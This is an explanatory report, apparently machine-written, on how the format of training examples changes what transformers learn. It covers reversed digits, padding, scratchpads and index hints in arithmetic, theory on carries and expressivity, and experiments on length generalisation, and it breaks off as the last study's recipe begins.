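# Whether the surface format of training examples changes what a transformer learns

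## What a format change is, and what it could change in a transformer

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, learns from examples given to it as strings of symbols. A *format change* rewrites these strings without changing the underlying task or its correct answers. For example, it can reverse the digits of a number, add parentheses that do not alter the value of an arithmetic expression, or add a special character to mark where each example begins and ends.

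Changing the format of training examples sometimes makes a large difference to how well a transformer performs after training, and the reason isn't obvious. The new format may only standardise the input and output while the network does the same work in between, or it may lead the network to get its answers in a different way. Much of the research uses arithmetic, where an experimenter can rewrite every example by rule and check every answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained small networks from scratch on sums such as 128+367. Their plain format writes this example as `128+367=495`. Their reverse format writes the answer's digits starting from the units and puts a dollar sign at each end of the line, giving `$128+367=594$`. They also used two longer formats that write out the carries before the answer.

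### From a line of text to a prediction

Software first cuts the line into tokens, units of text from the network's fixed vocabulary. In commercial models a token is often a whole word or a chunk of one. Lee and colleagues used single characters, so `128+367=495` is eleven tokens. Each token then becomes a list of numbers called an embedding. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists, explains that attention, the central mechanism of a transformer, does not by itself account for the order of tokens. The network therefore adds a position encoding to each embedding, which is another set of numbers that indicates where the token is in the line. Without it, the 1 in 128 and the 1 in 821 would enter the network as identical embeddings.

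Attention lets each position draw information from other positions, with more coming from the more relevant ones. In the models discussed here, those are always earlier positions. At the equals sign, for example, attention could collect the two hundreds digits, 1 and 3. A feed-forward layer then transforms the information at each position separately, and might turn the 1 and the 3 into a 4. A transformer stacks several rounds of these two operations. The smallest model in Lee and colleagues' experiments has six rounds and about 10.6 million adjustable numbers, or weights.

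The network is trained to predict the next token. At every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the token that comes next more probable. The loss is the penalty for a poor prediction. The answer "495" therefore requires three separate predictions: 4 after `128+367=`, then 9 after `128+367=4`, then 5 after `128+367=49`.

The format changes which predictions the network is trained to make, even though the sum is the same. In plain format, the network has to predict the 4 in the hundreds place before it has written any lower digit, although that 4 depends on whether the lower columns carry. In reverse format, it starts with the 5, which it can work out from the 8 and 7 alone. Lee and colleagues attribute a marked gain in accuracy to this difference.

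### Four kinds of format change

Here is the same sum in several formats.

| How the example reads | What is different | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| `128+367=495` | nothing: plain format | none |
| `$128+367=495$` | a dollar sign at each end | constant symbol |
| `128+367=594` | answer runs units first | re-encoding |
| `+ 128 367 = 495` | operator comes first (prefix notation) | re-encoding |
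| `10000000+101101111=111101111` | numbers in base two | re-encoding |
| `(128+367)=495` | parentheses that alter nothing | structure mark |
| `128+367: 5 carry 1, 9 carry 0, 4 carry 0; 495` | working before the answer | scratchpad |

A *constant symbol* is an added token that is the same in every example and so carries no information about the answer, but adding one can still raise accuracy. When Lee and colleagues trained on 10,000 plain-format sums of up to three digits, accuracy was 88.17% without dollar signs and 97.76% with them. Padding every number with zeros to a fixed length, so that 112+29=141 becomes 112+029=0141, gave almost the same accuracy, 97.74%. Their reverse format also includes dollar signs, so its results reflect both that change and the change in digit order. As a check, they ran the plain format with dollar signs, and it still did worse than the reverse format.

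One idea is that an empty symbol helps by giving the model extra room to compute. *Think before you speak* (2023), a study of language models trained with added "pause" tokens, notes that a layer working on K tokens performs K parallel computations, and that adding M pause tokens raises the number to K+M. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and low numerical precision can compute some functions only with enough pause tokens. In their experiments, two-layer networks learned parity (whether a string holds an odd or even number of ones) with pause tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them.

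This account does not seem to fit the dollar signs, though. Neither sign can do any of the adding, because the opening sign can't attend to the digits that follow it and the closing sign comes after the answer is complete. Something else must be responsible for the nine or ten points. It could be a clearer boundary between examples, but that is only a guess.

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports a trial that put extra tokens where they could help, between the question and the first answer digit. Replacing "=" with the word "equals" added prediction steps there, but the loss did not improve. The other trials in that list start from a single-layer network. If this one did too, the result is expected, because a position can pass on what it has computed only to a later layer, and a single-layer network has no later layer.

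A *re-encoding* is a reversible rewriting of the same content, so anyone who knows the rule can recover the original exactly. It can still change the steps needed to reach the answer a good deal. In base ten, adding 128 and 367 requires a carry out of the units column. In base two, the same sum has no carries, because 128 is a 1 followed by zeros, and 367 has a 0 where 128 has its 1.

A *structure mark* makes explicit something that the reader could have worked out from the example, such as a digit's place value or which operation comes first. The parentheses in 2+(3×4) are a structure mark because multiplication comes first anyway, and the value is 14 with or without them. Adding parentheses to get (2+3)×4 raises the value from 14 to 20, so training on examples like that means training on a different problem, and any difference in the result isn't evidence about format. Even redundant parentheses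 can give information to a network at the start of training, because it hasn't yet learned that multiplication comes first and would otherwise have to infer this from the answers.

A *scratchpad* is a set of intermediate steps written into the training example before the answer. It is a borderline case of a format change. The steps follow from the question and leave the final answer unchanged, but they are part of the output, so the network is trained to predict them. In the plain example it predicts only three answer digits, while in the scratchpad version it also predicts a digit and a carry for every column. When the trained network runs, it produces these steps one by one and takes them back in as input. London and Kanade distinguish this from using pause tokens, because pause tokens widen the parallel computation, while a chain of written steps lengthens the sequential computation and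 can express strictly more.

To test how much the content of the steps matters, Lee and colleagues put random digits, random carries or both into the scratchpad and left the final answer correct. The networks still reached full accuracy, but they needed more examples. So correct steps help, but a network can learn to add without them. A gain from a scratchpad may come from the extra targets or the extra steps, which makes it weaker evidence about format than a gain from reversing digits.

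### Function, algorithm and weights

"What the network learns" can mean its function, its algorithm or its weights, so a claim that a format changes it has to specify which. The *function* is the pairing of inputs with outputs, such as 128 and 367 with their sum, 495. The *algorithm* is the sequence of intermediate quantities the network computes to get from input to output, such as column sums and carries. The *weights* are the network's adjustable numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a common view of how the three relate, in which a network learns weights that implement an algorithm, and different parts of the network carry out different steps.

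Networks can compute the same function using different algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) devised six algorithms by hand for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and inspect the result, and two rely on counting to detect duplicates. For each algorithm, they generated 100 networks with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks scored above 96%, so accuracy alone could not distinguish sorting from counting. A measure based on the networks' internal representations did distinguish them, averaging 0.43 between the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

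Those networks had their algorithms built in. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that ordinary training can also arrive at different algorithms for one task. Their task was addition modulo 59, in which the count returns to 0 after 58, as hours do after 12. All the networks in question place the numbers around a circle. Those that use the Clock algorithm add the two angles. Those that use the Pizza algorithm take the midpoint between the two points and work out which slice of the circle it falls in. For inputs a and b, the score each algorithm gives to a candidate answer c is

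- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

where w sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle. Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum. But the Pizza score has an extra factor that depends on the gap between a and b, and it shrinks towards nothing when the two lie on opposite sides of the circle. That leaves a visible trace. After Zhong and colleagues cut the embeddings down to a single circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at particular gaps, while the Clock network's accuracy did not vary with the gap.

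In this result, small changes to the network's settings and starting weights were enough to switch the algorithm it learned, even though the training set stayed the same. So if someone trains one network on plain sums and one on reversed sums and finds two algorithms, the format may not have caused the difference. Testing whether it did requires several runs per format, each with its own seed (the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data). Networks trained on different formats have to differ more than networks trained on the same format with different seeds.

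If one network writes an answer as 594 and another writes it in reverse as 495, anyone comparing them has to translate between the formats first. Sun and Toneva also note from earlier work that one algorithm can match several circuits (the parts of a network that carry it out), and one circuit can match several algorithms. Whether two networks share an algorithm therefore depends partly on how finely one describes it.

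### Three possible outcomes

A change of training format may leave the network learning *the same algorithm* at the same rate. The learning curves for the two formats (accuracy against amount of training) would then differ only by the variation between random seeds, and the networks would fail on the same sums. Both networks should also contain the same intermediate quantities, such as the carry from the units column, and use them in the same way. Researchers can test how a network uses these quantities by activation patching, which replaces an internal value with one from another input.

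A format change may instead lead to *the same algorithm at a different learning speed*. The learning curves then separate during training and meet at the end. One format might need 2,000 examples and the other 10,000, after which the two networks make the same mistakes and compute the same intermediate quantities. If training stops early, with both formats given the same modest amount of data, the slower one will have lower accuracy, and that gap could reflect either a delay or a different algorithm.

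*A different algorithm* should leave differences that more training does not remove. The networks might fail on different kinds of sum, as the Pizza networks do with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, or one might contain an intermediate quantity that the other lacks. Length generalisation, meaning correct answers on inputs longer than any in training, is another possible sign. It is ambiguous, though, because a network with a sound method of adding can still fail on longer numbers if training never used the position encodings they need.

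### Format in training and format in the prompt

This report concerns the format of training examples, where two formats produce two sets of weights. Prompt sensitivity is a different, better-known effect in which the weights stay fixed and the format of the text given to a finished model changes. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave already trained models a few worked examples followed by a question, and varied only the character separating the examples, trying 30 in all. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B, all models from 2024. Llama scored 52.0% with a line break and 33.7% with an ampersand.

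The network is the same each time, so a difference in learning can't explain those gaps. The separator changes how the network processes the input. In a task where Llama had to look up an entry in a list, replacing a space with a line break raised the attention scores on the relevant entry by 25%. Part of the reported sensitivity may come from the scoring rather than the models. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that rigid answer-matching often marks a correct answer wrong because of how the model worded it, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt. This could also explain some of the spread between separators.

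Training in one format and testing in another mixes up the two effects. A network trained on reversed sums will do badly on a test that requires plain answers, whatever it has learned about addition, so a fair comparison tests each network in its own format.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) divides remedies for prompt sensitivity into those applied when the model is in use, which leave the weights alone, and those applied in training, which change them. Training on varied formats does not always work. Su and colleagues fine-tuned a model with randomly varied separators and found no improvement, possibly because their training data contained no prompts with worked examples. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the trainable weights, at least two phrasings of the same prompt pushed the weight in opposite directions during training, and averaging across phrasings cancelled about a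 fifth of the total push. So the wording of a training example affects how the weights change, though different weights can still carry out the same algorithm.

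## Theory: why an equivalent format can be a different learning problem

A network writes its answer one token at a time, so the probability it gives to a whole answer is a product of single-token probabilities. This is the chain rule. For a question x and a four-digit answer y₁y₂y₃y₄,

P(y₁y₂y₃y₄ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × P(y₄ | x, y₁, y₂, y₃)

where the bar means "given". The rule works just as well from the other end, starting with P(y₄ | x) and finishing with P(y₁ | x, y₂, y₃, y₄). Both products equal the probability of the whole answer, so at that level digit order makes no difference. But the factors are not the same, and training acts on the factors, because the loss adds up one penalty for each token.

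In an addition problem, the question completely determines the answer, so a perfect predictor would make every factor equal to 1 in either order. The two formats differ in how much work it takes to find each digit.

### Where the carry comes from

The sums 455+544 and 455+545 differ in only one units digit, but every digit of the answer changes, from 0999 (padded to four digits) to 1000. In plain format, the network first has to choose between 0 and 1 for the thousands place. The tens and hundreds columns each add to 9 in both sums, so they pass on any carry they receive, and the choice depends on the units digits. In reverse format, the network first has to choose between 9 and 0 for the units place, which it can do from 5+4 or 5+5 alone.

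Lee and colleagues state the general point as two lemmas about adding n-digit numbers A and B:

- **Lemma 1.** An algorithm that outputs the digits of the sum from the highest place down must have access to all digits of A and B from the first digit it outputs.
- **Lemma 2.** There is an algorithm that outputs the digits from the units up and, at each position, needs only the two operand digits there and the carry from the previous position.

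Lemma 1 describes the worst case. A column's two digits determine its outgoing carry unless they add to exactly 9, as 10 of the 100 possible pairs do. With random digits, the highest column therefore determines the first answer digit 90% of the time, and the highest two columns determine it 99% of the time. A network could ignore most of the input and still get that digit right on nearly every random sum.

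Lemma 2 has a gap if we want to apply it to a transformer. The algorithm uses the carry from the previous column, and the reverse format doesn't write carries down. Fortunately, the network can recover the carry from the digit it has just written. Suppose a column has operand digits a and b and written digit s. Then

a + b + carry in = s + 10 × carry out

When two numbers are added, each carry is 0 or 1. If the carry out is 0, then s equals a+b plus the carry in, so s is at least a+b. If the carry out is 1, then s is at most a+b−9. So the carry out is 1 exactly when a+b is greater than s.

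The tens column of the example shows this at work. It holds a 5 and a 4 in both sums. In 455+545 the network has written 0 there, and 9 is greater than 0, so there is a carry. In 455+544 it has written 9, and there is none. Each new digit thus depends on at most five others: the two operand digits in its own column, the two in the column before, and the last digit written. That number stays the same however long the operands are. (With three or more operands the carry can exceed 1, and a yes-or-no comparison is no longer enough.)

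In the plain format, the network can also use the digits it has already written, but they are less useful. The digit one place higher shows the carry *out of* the current column, whereas the network needs the carry *into* it to write the current digit. Unless the column adds to 9, the network can work out that carry only from the lower columns.

Even so, the five digits are not easy to find. In `455+545=00`, the network has to identify the hundreds digits, whose positions shift with the length of the numbers.

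### Written steps and serial computation

Reversing an answer reorders the predictions, whereas a scratchpad adds new ones before the answer. The added predictions matter because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential operations to produce each token, however long the input.

Complexity theory has a class that captures this limit. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, where the circuits may use gates that take a majority vote over many inputs. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, essentially all known results place transformers that answer at once inside TC⁰, and written steps take them beyond it. How far beyond depends on the number of steps, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out:

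| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | at most the problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| proportional to n | at least every task that a finite-state machine can do |
| polynomial in n | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The positive results in the table assume an idealised transformer. Its attention spreads evenly over the tokens it selects, each position attends only to strictly earlier ones, and its normalisation step is slightly more general than usual. The claim that linear steps add expressive power also depends on the standard conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹.

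Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, build a transformer that computes a circuit with T gates, one gate per written step. At each step, attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs, a feed-forward layer computes the output, and the network writes that output as the next token. Later steps can use this value from the first layer onward, so the number of layers limits only the serial computation within each step. The construction allows different parameters for each input length.

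Li and colleagues also ran an experiment to separate the benefit of these extra steps from the benefit of a scratchpad's extra targets. One group of networks learned to write the intermediate results and then read them back. Another group, the "hint" condition, had to predict the same results at the input token positions but never received them as input.

On three tasks that researchers believe to be inherently serial, writing the steps always worked better than the hints, by a wide margin in shallow networks. On one of these tasks, combining a long series of rearrangements of five objects, accuracy without written steps was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing. So extra targets can't explain the whole benefit, at least on tasks of this kind.

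Expressive power can't explain why reversing the digits helps with addition. Two-number addition is in TC⁰, so a transformer doesn't need written steps to express it, and the reverse format adds no steps before the first answer digit anyway. Whether a transformer can represent a solution is a separate question from whether training can find it. Li and colleagues' task of adding a list of numbers modulo 7 is parallelisable, but transformers still did much better on it with written steps than with hints when the inputs were long.

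### Targets that depend on many tokens at once

Training improves a network gradually by building on partial success, and there is little to build on if no small group of input tokens gives any clue to the answer. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this idea with the globality degree, the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, carry non-negligible information about the target. "Non-negligible" means that the information shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n as the input length n grows.

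In the main example, the input lists the links of a graph whose 2n points form either one ring or two equal rings, and the network must decide whether two marked points are connected. Any n−1 links look statistically the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. A network with 10 million weights failed to learn the task within 100,000 training iterations once n reached 7.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing if and only if the globality stays constant as the input grows. For a variant of the ring puzzle, they proved one direction of this, that high globality prevents learning. The proof covers polynomial-size transformers that attend in both directions, start from random weights and are trained by limited-precision gradient descent. They note that causal masking (attending only to earlier tokens) or a convenient position encoding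 could make some targets with higher globality learnable.

A well-chosen scratchpad removes the difficulty. Suppose the task is to multiply k particular bits out of n, each of them +1 or −1, where k is at most half of n. Any k−1 of these bits reveal nothing about the product, so the globality is k. Now let the training example include the running products:

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = y₁x₂, y₃ = y₂x₃, and so on up to yₖ

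Each target now depends on two earlier tokens, and the globality drops to 2. For the ring puzzle, a scratchpad that follows the links from one marked point lowers the globality to 3.

The content of the steps is essential here. Abbe and colleagues extended their proof to a scratchpad that the network fills in without any training signal for the individual steps, and the barrier remained. London and Kanade's finding that pause tokens helped small networks learn parity is consistent with this result. Their task used every bit in the string, so a count of the ones gives the answer directly and the target isn't high-globality.

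Lee and colleagues describe plain addition as global, meaning that an exact algorithm must read the whole input. Under Abbe and colleagues' definition, however, plain addition has low globality, so high globality does not explain why it is hard. The two operand digits in a column leave only two candidates for the answer digit there, and the hundreds digits help predict whether the thousands digit is 0 or 1. A network can therefore start learning in either format. The measure concerns this initial progress and is less useful for explaining difficulty with the rare long carries that remain afterwards.

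Some proofs about parity now describe the training process itself. In *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, Huang, Liang and Yang (2025) study a transformer with one attention layer and one linear layer that learns, from worked steps, whether a string of a's and b's contains an even number of b's. They show that gradient descent reaches a solution in two phases. In the first, the attention layer grows quickly until its outputs for "even" and "odd" cases are separable. In the second, the attention layer barely changes while the linear layer settles on a boundary between those outputs, and the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps.

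The training also includes a second task, which amounts to checking whether the first and last symbols of a string match. This task is related to parity because computing a running parity only requires comparing two symbols at each step. A network trained only on the matching task could solve parity without further training if it wrote out suitable steps at test time.

The setting is far from ordinary practice. All weights start at zero, every combination of symbol and position has its own embedding, and the learning rates change at a chosen moment. The proof still goes further than the earlier ones that Huang and colleagues describe. Kim and Suzuki trained only the attention layer, and Wen and colleagues analysed three training steps without showing that training converges.

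### Short programs and longer inputs

A network can fit its training examples with a method that fails on longer ones. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, propose a rule for when this will happen, based on a small programming language called RASP-L. Its programs have no loops or branches. Each line either transforms every token separately or gathers information from earlier positions, as attention does. Each line also compiles into at most one transformer layer. Programs can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

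Their conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs when three conditions hold:

- a single transformer can perform the task correctly at every length;
- a short RASP-L program describes how;
- the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them while failing on other inputs.

Addition in its usual form does badly by this standard. Carries move from right to left while the answer is written from left to right, and matching digits of the same place value takes arithmetic on their positions. Zhou and colleagues fixed the first problem by reversing the answer, so that the digit just written acts as a built-in scratchpad for the carry. They fixed the second by putting a letter before each digit to show its place. With both changes, 54+37=91 becomes `a5b4+a3b7>b1a9`. The letters, which they call index hints, are structure marks.

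They then tested networks on 50-digit sums with the longest possible chain of carries. With index hints, most networks trained on reversed answers were perfect once training included sums of more than 40 digits, but none generalised when trained on answers in the usual order. This fits the conjecture, because the shortest program they found for the usual order is much longer than the one for reversed order.

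Networks also generalised with the digits in the usual order when the training data was rebalanced so that long carry chains were common. A format may matter mainly because it determines how hard it is to rule out shortcuts with the training set.

Scratchpads can also make learning worse. Zhou and colleagues designed one for the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a list, which a short program can do. The scratchpad's steps look natural to a person, but no short program can produce them. Networks trained with it learned more slowly and gave fewer correct final answers than networks trained without a scratchpad.

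The conjecture's weak point is the phrase "short program". Zhou and colleagues classed tasks as hard when they couldn't write a short program for them, which doesn't prove that none exists. Later researchers have largely moved to C-RASP, a related language based on counting, whose limits are easier to establish. For tasks that a finite-state machine can do, *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives an exact procedure for deciding whether a C-RASP program exists. In its experiments, networks generalised reliably on tasks that have such a program, while on the others accuracy collapsed beyond the training length.

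C-RASP gives no bound on the input lengths or the number of examples that training requires, which *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) lists as an open problem. There may be no general solution, since *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute such a bound for transformers with two or more layers. Bounds exist for a restricted part of C-RASP, and they grow exponentially.

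Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) also found a limit on the benefits of written steps. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, they asked which tasks a transformer can learn from short worked examples and then carry out on longer ones. With a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, any task whose written steps follow a C-RASP program is still inside TC⁰. Written steps do add the power shown in Merrill and Sabharwal's table, but under these conditions the theory doesn't guarantee that a network will keep it beyond its training lengths.

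Kraus and colleagues get past this barrier by changing the format. They give each position its own marker, called a signpost token, from a vocabulary that grows with the input. They also write the steps as a record of changes in value, so the network can find the current value by counting changes instead of searching for the latest entry. With both changes to the format, a network that writes out its steps can in theory simulate any computer program and still generalise to longer inputs.

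For parity, recording only the changes is enough. Given 1101, the network writes E O E O, alternating "even" and "odd" until it has one more symbol than there are ones in the input, and the last symbol is the answer. It doesn't have to track its position in the input. Networks trained this way on inputs of up to 30 tokens generalised to 60, while those trained on ordinary worked steps did not.

On the task of rearranging five objects, signposts let networks handle inputs 1.7 times as long as those in training, and adding the record of changes improved on that. These results come from the three best training runs, judged on validation data that included longer inputs, so they show the format's potential more than its typical performance.

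### From possible algorithms to learned ones

All of these results concern what a transformer could compute, or what it would learn under stated conditions. Zhou and colleagues state that their conjecture predicts behaviour, and they do not claim that a trained network's weights resemble the compiled program. Similarly, Li and colleagues' gate-by-gate construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would produce them.

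Theory can sometimes show that two formats must lead to different algorithms. If a task lies outside TC⁰, no transformer can solve it at every length by answering immediately, so a transformer that solves it at every length by writing out steps must use a different algorithm. Theory can't show this for addition, because an exact method exists for both digit orders.

Even within the reverse format, a network could find the carry in two ways. It might compare a+b with the digit it has just written, or ignore that digit and work out the carry again from all the lower columns. Both methods give correct answers on every training example. An experimenter could tell them apart by giving the network 455+544 and replacing its first written digit, 9, with a 0. A network that uses the comparison would infer a carry and write 0 in the tens place, while one that recalculates from the operands would still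 write 9.

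## Training on differently formatted arithmetic: accuracy, data needs and longer numbers

Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on networks trained to add three-digit numbers. They gave each network a sum with the first two answer digits already filled in, at least one of them wrong, and checked the next digit it wrote. In reverse format, the next digit is the hundreds digit, which depends on the carry from the tens column. The reverse-format network got this digit right 81.26% of the time when the filled-in digits were random, and 90.47% of the time when only the tens digit was wrong, by one. Its errors were never larger than one, so it added the two hundreds digits correctly and went wrong only on the carry.

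A network that recalculates the carry from the operands would score 100% on both versions. With random operands, a network that always compares a+b with the written digit would score roughly 70% and 78%, respectively. The real network's scores are between these. It may combine the two methods, or it may apply some other rule to the written digit that matches the comparison only when the digit is correct.

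Given the first two digits of a three-digit answer, the plain-format network has to produce the units digit, which depends only on the two units digits in the question. Yet replacing the first two digits with random ones cut its accuracy to 49.88%, while changing the tens digit by one left it at 99.85%. Lee and colleagues infer that the network relies in some complicated way on the digits it has already written. A wrong leading digit might also disrupt how the network tracks the answer's length, and so which column comes next. Either way, the network depends on information that a correct method doesn't need. This is some evidence that the two formats produced different algorithms, but the comparison is weak because the tested digit is in a different column in each format.

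### The cost in examples and in tokens

The main experiment kept the network and the task fixed and varied the format. The training sets ranged from 500 to 40,000 sums of numbers with up to three digits. The set of 10,000 had all 100 one-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, with equal numbers of sums with zero, one, two and three carries. The test used 10,000 sums not in the training data.

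| Format | Examples needed for full accuracy | Tokens per example | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | never reached it; slightly above 85% with 10,000 | 13 | – |
| reverse | more than 4,000 | 15 | more than 60,000 |
| simplified scratchpad | 2,000 | 64 | 128,000 |
| detailed scratchpad | 1,000 | 281 | 281,000 |

The simplified scratchpad records a digit and a carry for each column, and the detailed one spells out every step of the addition. The detailed scratchpad is the best choice when examples are scarce. When computation is limited, reverse format is the better choice because it reaches full accuracy with the least computation. It also needs less computation after training because the network generates less text for each answer.

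The plain runs in this comparison lacked the dollar signs, and adding those alone raised accuracy by nearly ten points at 10,000 examples. Reverse format scored 99.97% at that size, only about two points above plain format with the signs, so most of the gap there comes from the signs, which are the same in every example, rather than from the order of the digits. The signs also helped the reverse format. When both formats had them, the main advantage of reversal was that it needed fewer examples.

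Reversal matters more as the numbers grow. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with sums of up to 5, 7 and 10 digits. The plain format needed more examples as the digit limit rose, while the other formats needed about the same number. They also took networks that could already add numbers of one length and taught them the next length up. This took 1,000 to 5,000 new examples at every length in the reverse and scratchpad formats, but an increasing number in the plain format. When the new training data contained only four-digit sums, the plain network lost its ability to add shorter numbers, but the detailed-scratchpad network did not. This is what one would expect if the scratchpad network reuses the same steps for every length and the plain network does not.

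Some of a scratchpad's benefit could come from having extra tokens, whatever they contain. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained transformers with meaningless dots in place of written steps. The dots let a model solve a version of 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to a target, but only when it was trained on particular data. Like pause tokens, the dots let the network do more computation before it answers.

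### Writing out place value

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, tested whether writing each digit's place value into the text helps a model learn arithmetic. They trained T5, a pretrained language model, on just 1,000 addition questions. The results below are for a T5 with 220 million weights, averaged over five training sets.

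| How 832 appears | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| `832` | zero from five digits upwards |
| `8 3 2` | falls to zero at 15 digits |
| `8_3_2` | falls to zero at 15 digits |
| `0 8 3 2` (padded to a fixed length) | about 20% at 15 digits |
| `eight hundred thirty-two` | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits, then fails by 20 |
| `8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0` | close to 100% up to 15 digits |

Ordinary notation probably does badly because of the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. It might split 132 into "1" and "32" but 232 into "23" and "2", so the model can't rely on a token standing for one digit. Putting spaces between digits solves that problem, but the model still has to count digits to work out each one's place. The structure marks in the last row label each digit's place, so the model doesn't have to count. With these labels, Nogueira and colleagues trained models to add and subtract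 numbers of up to 60 digits accurately.

They also found that every notation reaches at least 97% accuracy with enough training data, so the large differences in the table are differences in sample efficiency. The models may all have learned the same algorithm, some later than others, but equal accuracy on number lengths seen in training can't establish that.

No notation let the models add numbers of lengths absent from their training data, even with 3 billion parameters. The place-value labels may have failed because a sixteenth digit needs the label `10e15`, which does not appear in training data made up of 15-digit numbers.

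### Two changes that work only together

The experiments described so far mostly change one thing at a time. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) combined two changes and found that the combined effect was not the sum of the separate effects. They trained a network with 124 million weights from scratch on 300,000 multiplications of numbers with up to five digits, and it had to write the product directly, without a scratchpad.

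| Format of the training examples | Accuracy, 4 × 4 digits | Accuracy, 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 8% | 1% |
| product reversed | 28% | 2% |
| padded with zeros to a fixed length | 73% | 59% |
| padded and reversed | 100% | 100% |

Reversal alone showed no benefit for multiplying five-digit numbers. Lee and colleagues also reported that reversal was not particularly effective for multiplication, and their numbers had no padding. With padding, a digit's position in the line reliably indicates its place value. Once the network can find the right digits, it can apparently benefit from writing them in a convenient order. Using both padding and reversal, Shen and colleagues got nearly perfect accuracy on multiplication up to 12 × 12 digits and 84% at 15 × 15.

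### What the networks fail on

A network that has learned the general procedure for addition should handle numbers, digits and lengths missing from its training data. Lee and colleagues tested all three. When they removed 500 numbers from the training data, the reverse-format network still got every test sum with those numbers right, so it had learned more than a list of answers.

Missing digits caused more trouble. In one trial, the training data had no number with a 5 in the units place, though 5s still appeared in the tens and hundreds. A network that used the same addition table for every column would have learned about 5 from the other columns. On sums with a 5 in the units place, accuracy fell from 99.90% to 66% for the reverse-format network and from 87.50% to 76.70% for the plain-format network. The reverse format had the higher ordinary accuracy but generalized less well on this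 test, although it did better than plain when the missing 5 was in the tens or hundreds.

A reverse-format network trained on numbers with one or three digits couldn't add numbers with two or four digits. The two-digit failure is more revealing because untrained position encodings can't explain it. A two-digit sum is shorter than a three-digit one, so training had covered all of its positions. Only the arrangement of the characters was new. In `$12+34=`, the plus sign is the fourth character, but in training it had always been the third or the fifth. The network had apparently learned a method that depended on characters appearing in fixed positions.

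A network trained with the detailed scratchpad on numbers of up to three digits received 8465+3541. It copied the numbers as 846 and 351, wrote that each had three digits, and then correctly worked out 846+351=1197. When the experimenters supplied every intermediate step correctly, it still wrote the final answer as 1206 instead of 12006. Lee and colleagues conclude that their models learned a mapping confined to the trained lengths and not a flexible algorithm. At least for this format, the errors suggest a narrower failure in copying numbers of unfamiliar length, because the column-by-column addition was correct.

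### Getting past the training length

If fixed positions are the problem, making positions less predictable should help. Shen and colleagues tested this on numbers of 2 to 10 digits, using examples that showed each column's sum before the answer. One format put spaces in random places. Another, the recursive scratchpad, also restated the digits still to be added and the partial answer after every column.

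| Format | 10 digits | 11 digits | 12 digits | 13 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| column sums only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| with random spaces | 100% | 99% | 9% | 0% |
| recursive scratchpad | 100% | 100% | 96% | 55% |

The recursive scratchpad helped only when the network had already been pretrained on text, whereas random spaces helped with or without that pretraining. Shen and colleagues got about the same gain as the recursive scratchpad without changing the format. They removed the usual position encoding and gave every token a random numerical tag, so that the network could distinguish two identical digits.

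Another of their experiments is, to my mind, better evidence that format alters what a network learns than any accuracy score on plain sums.

One experiment mixed bare sums with short dialogues in which a student asks a teacher to add two numbers. The dialogues had few four- and five-digit questions, while the bare sums had many. A network trained on dialogue alone scored 13% on five-digit questions in dialogue. Adding bare sums in the usual format gave 12%, while adding randomly spaced ones gave 82%. Both mixed networks scored at least 98% on the bare sums themselves, so they differed mainly in how well they could apply five-digit addition in dialogue. When the network had no position encoding, the usual format and random spacing both gave 99%.

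Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, went much further beyond the training length. They are a different team from Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, whose index hints they adopted. Their networks had 25 million weights and trained on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. The recipe had four parts:

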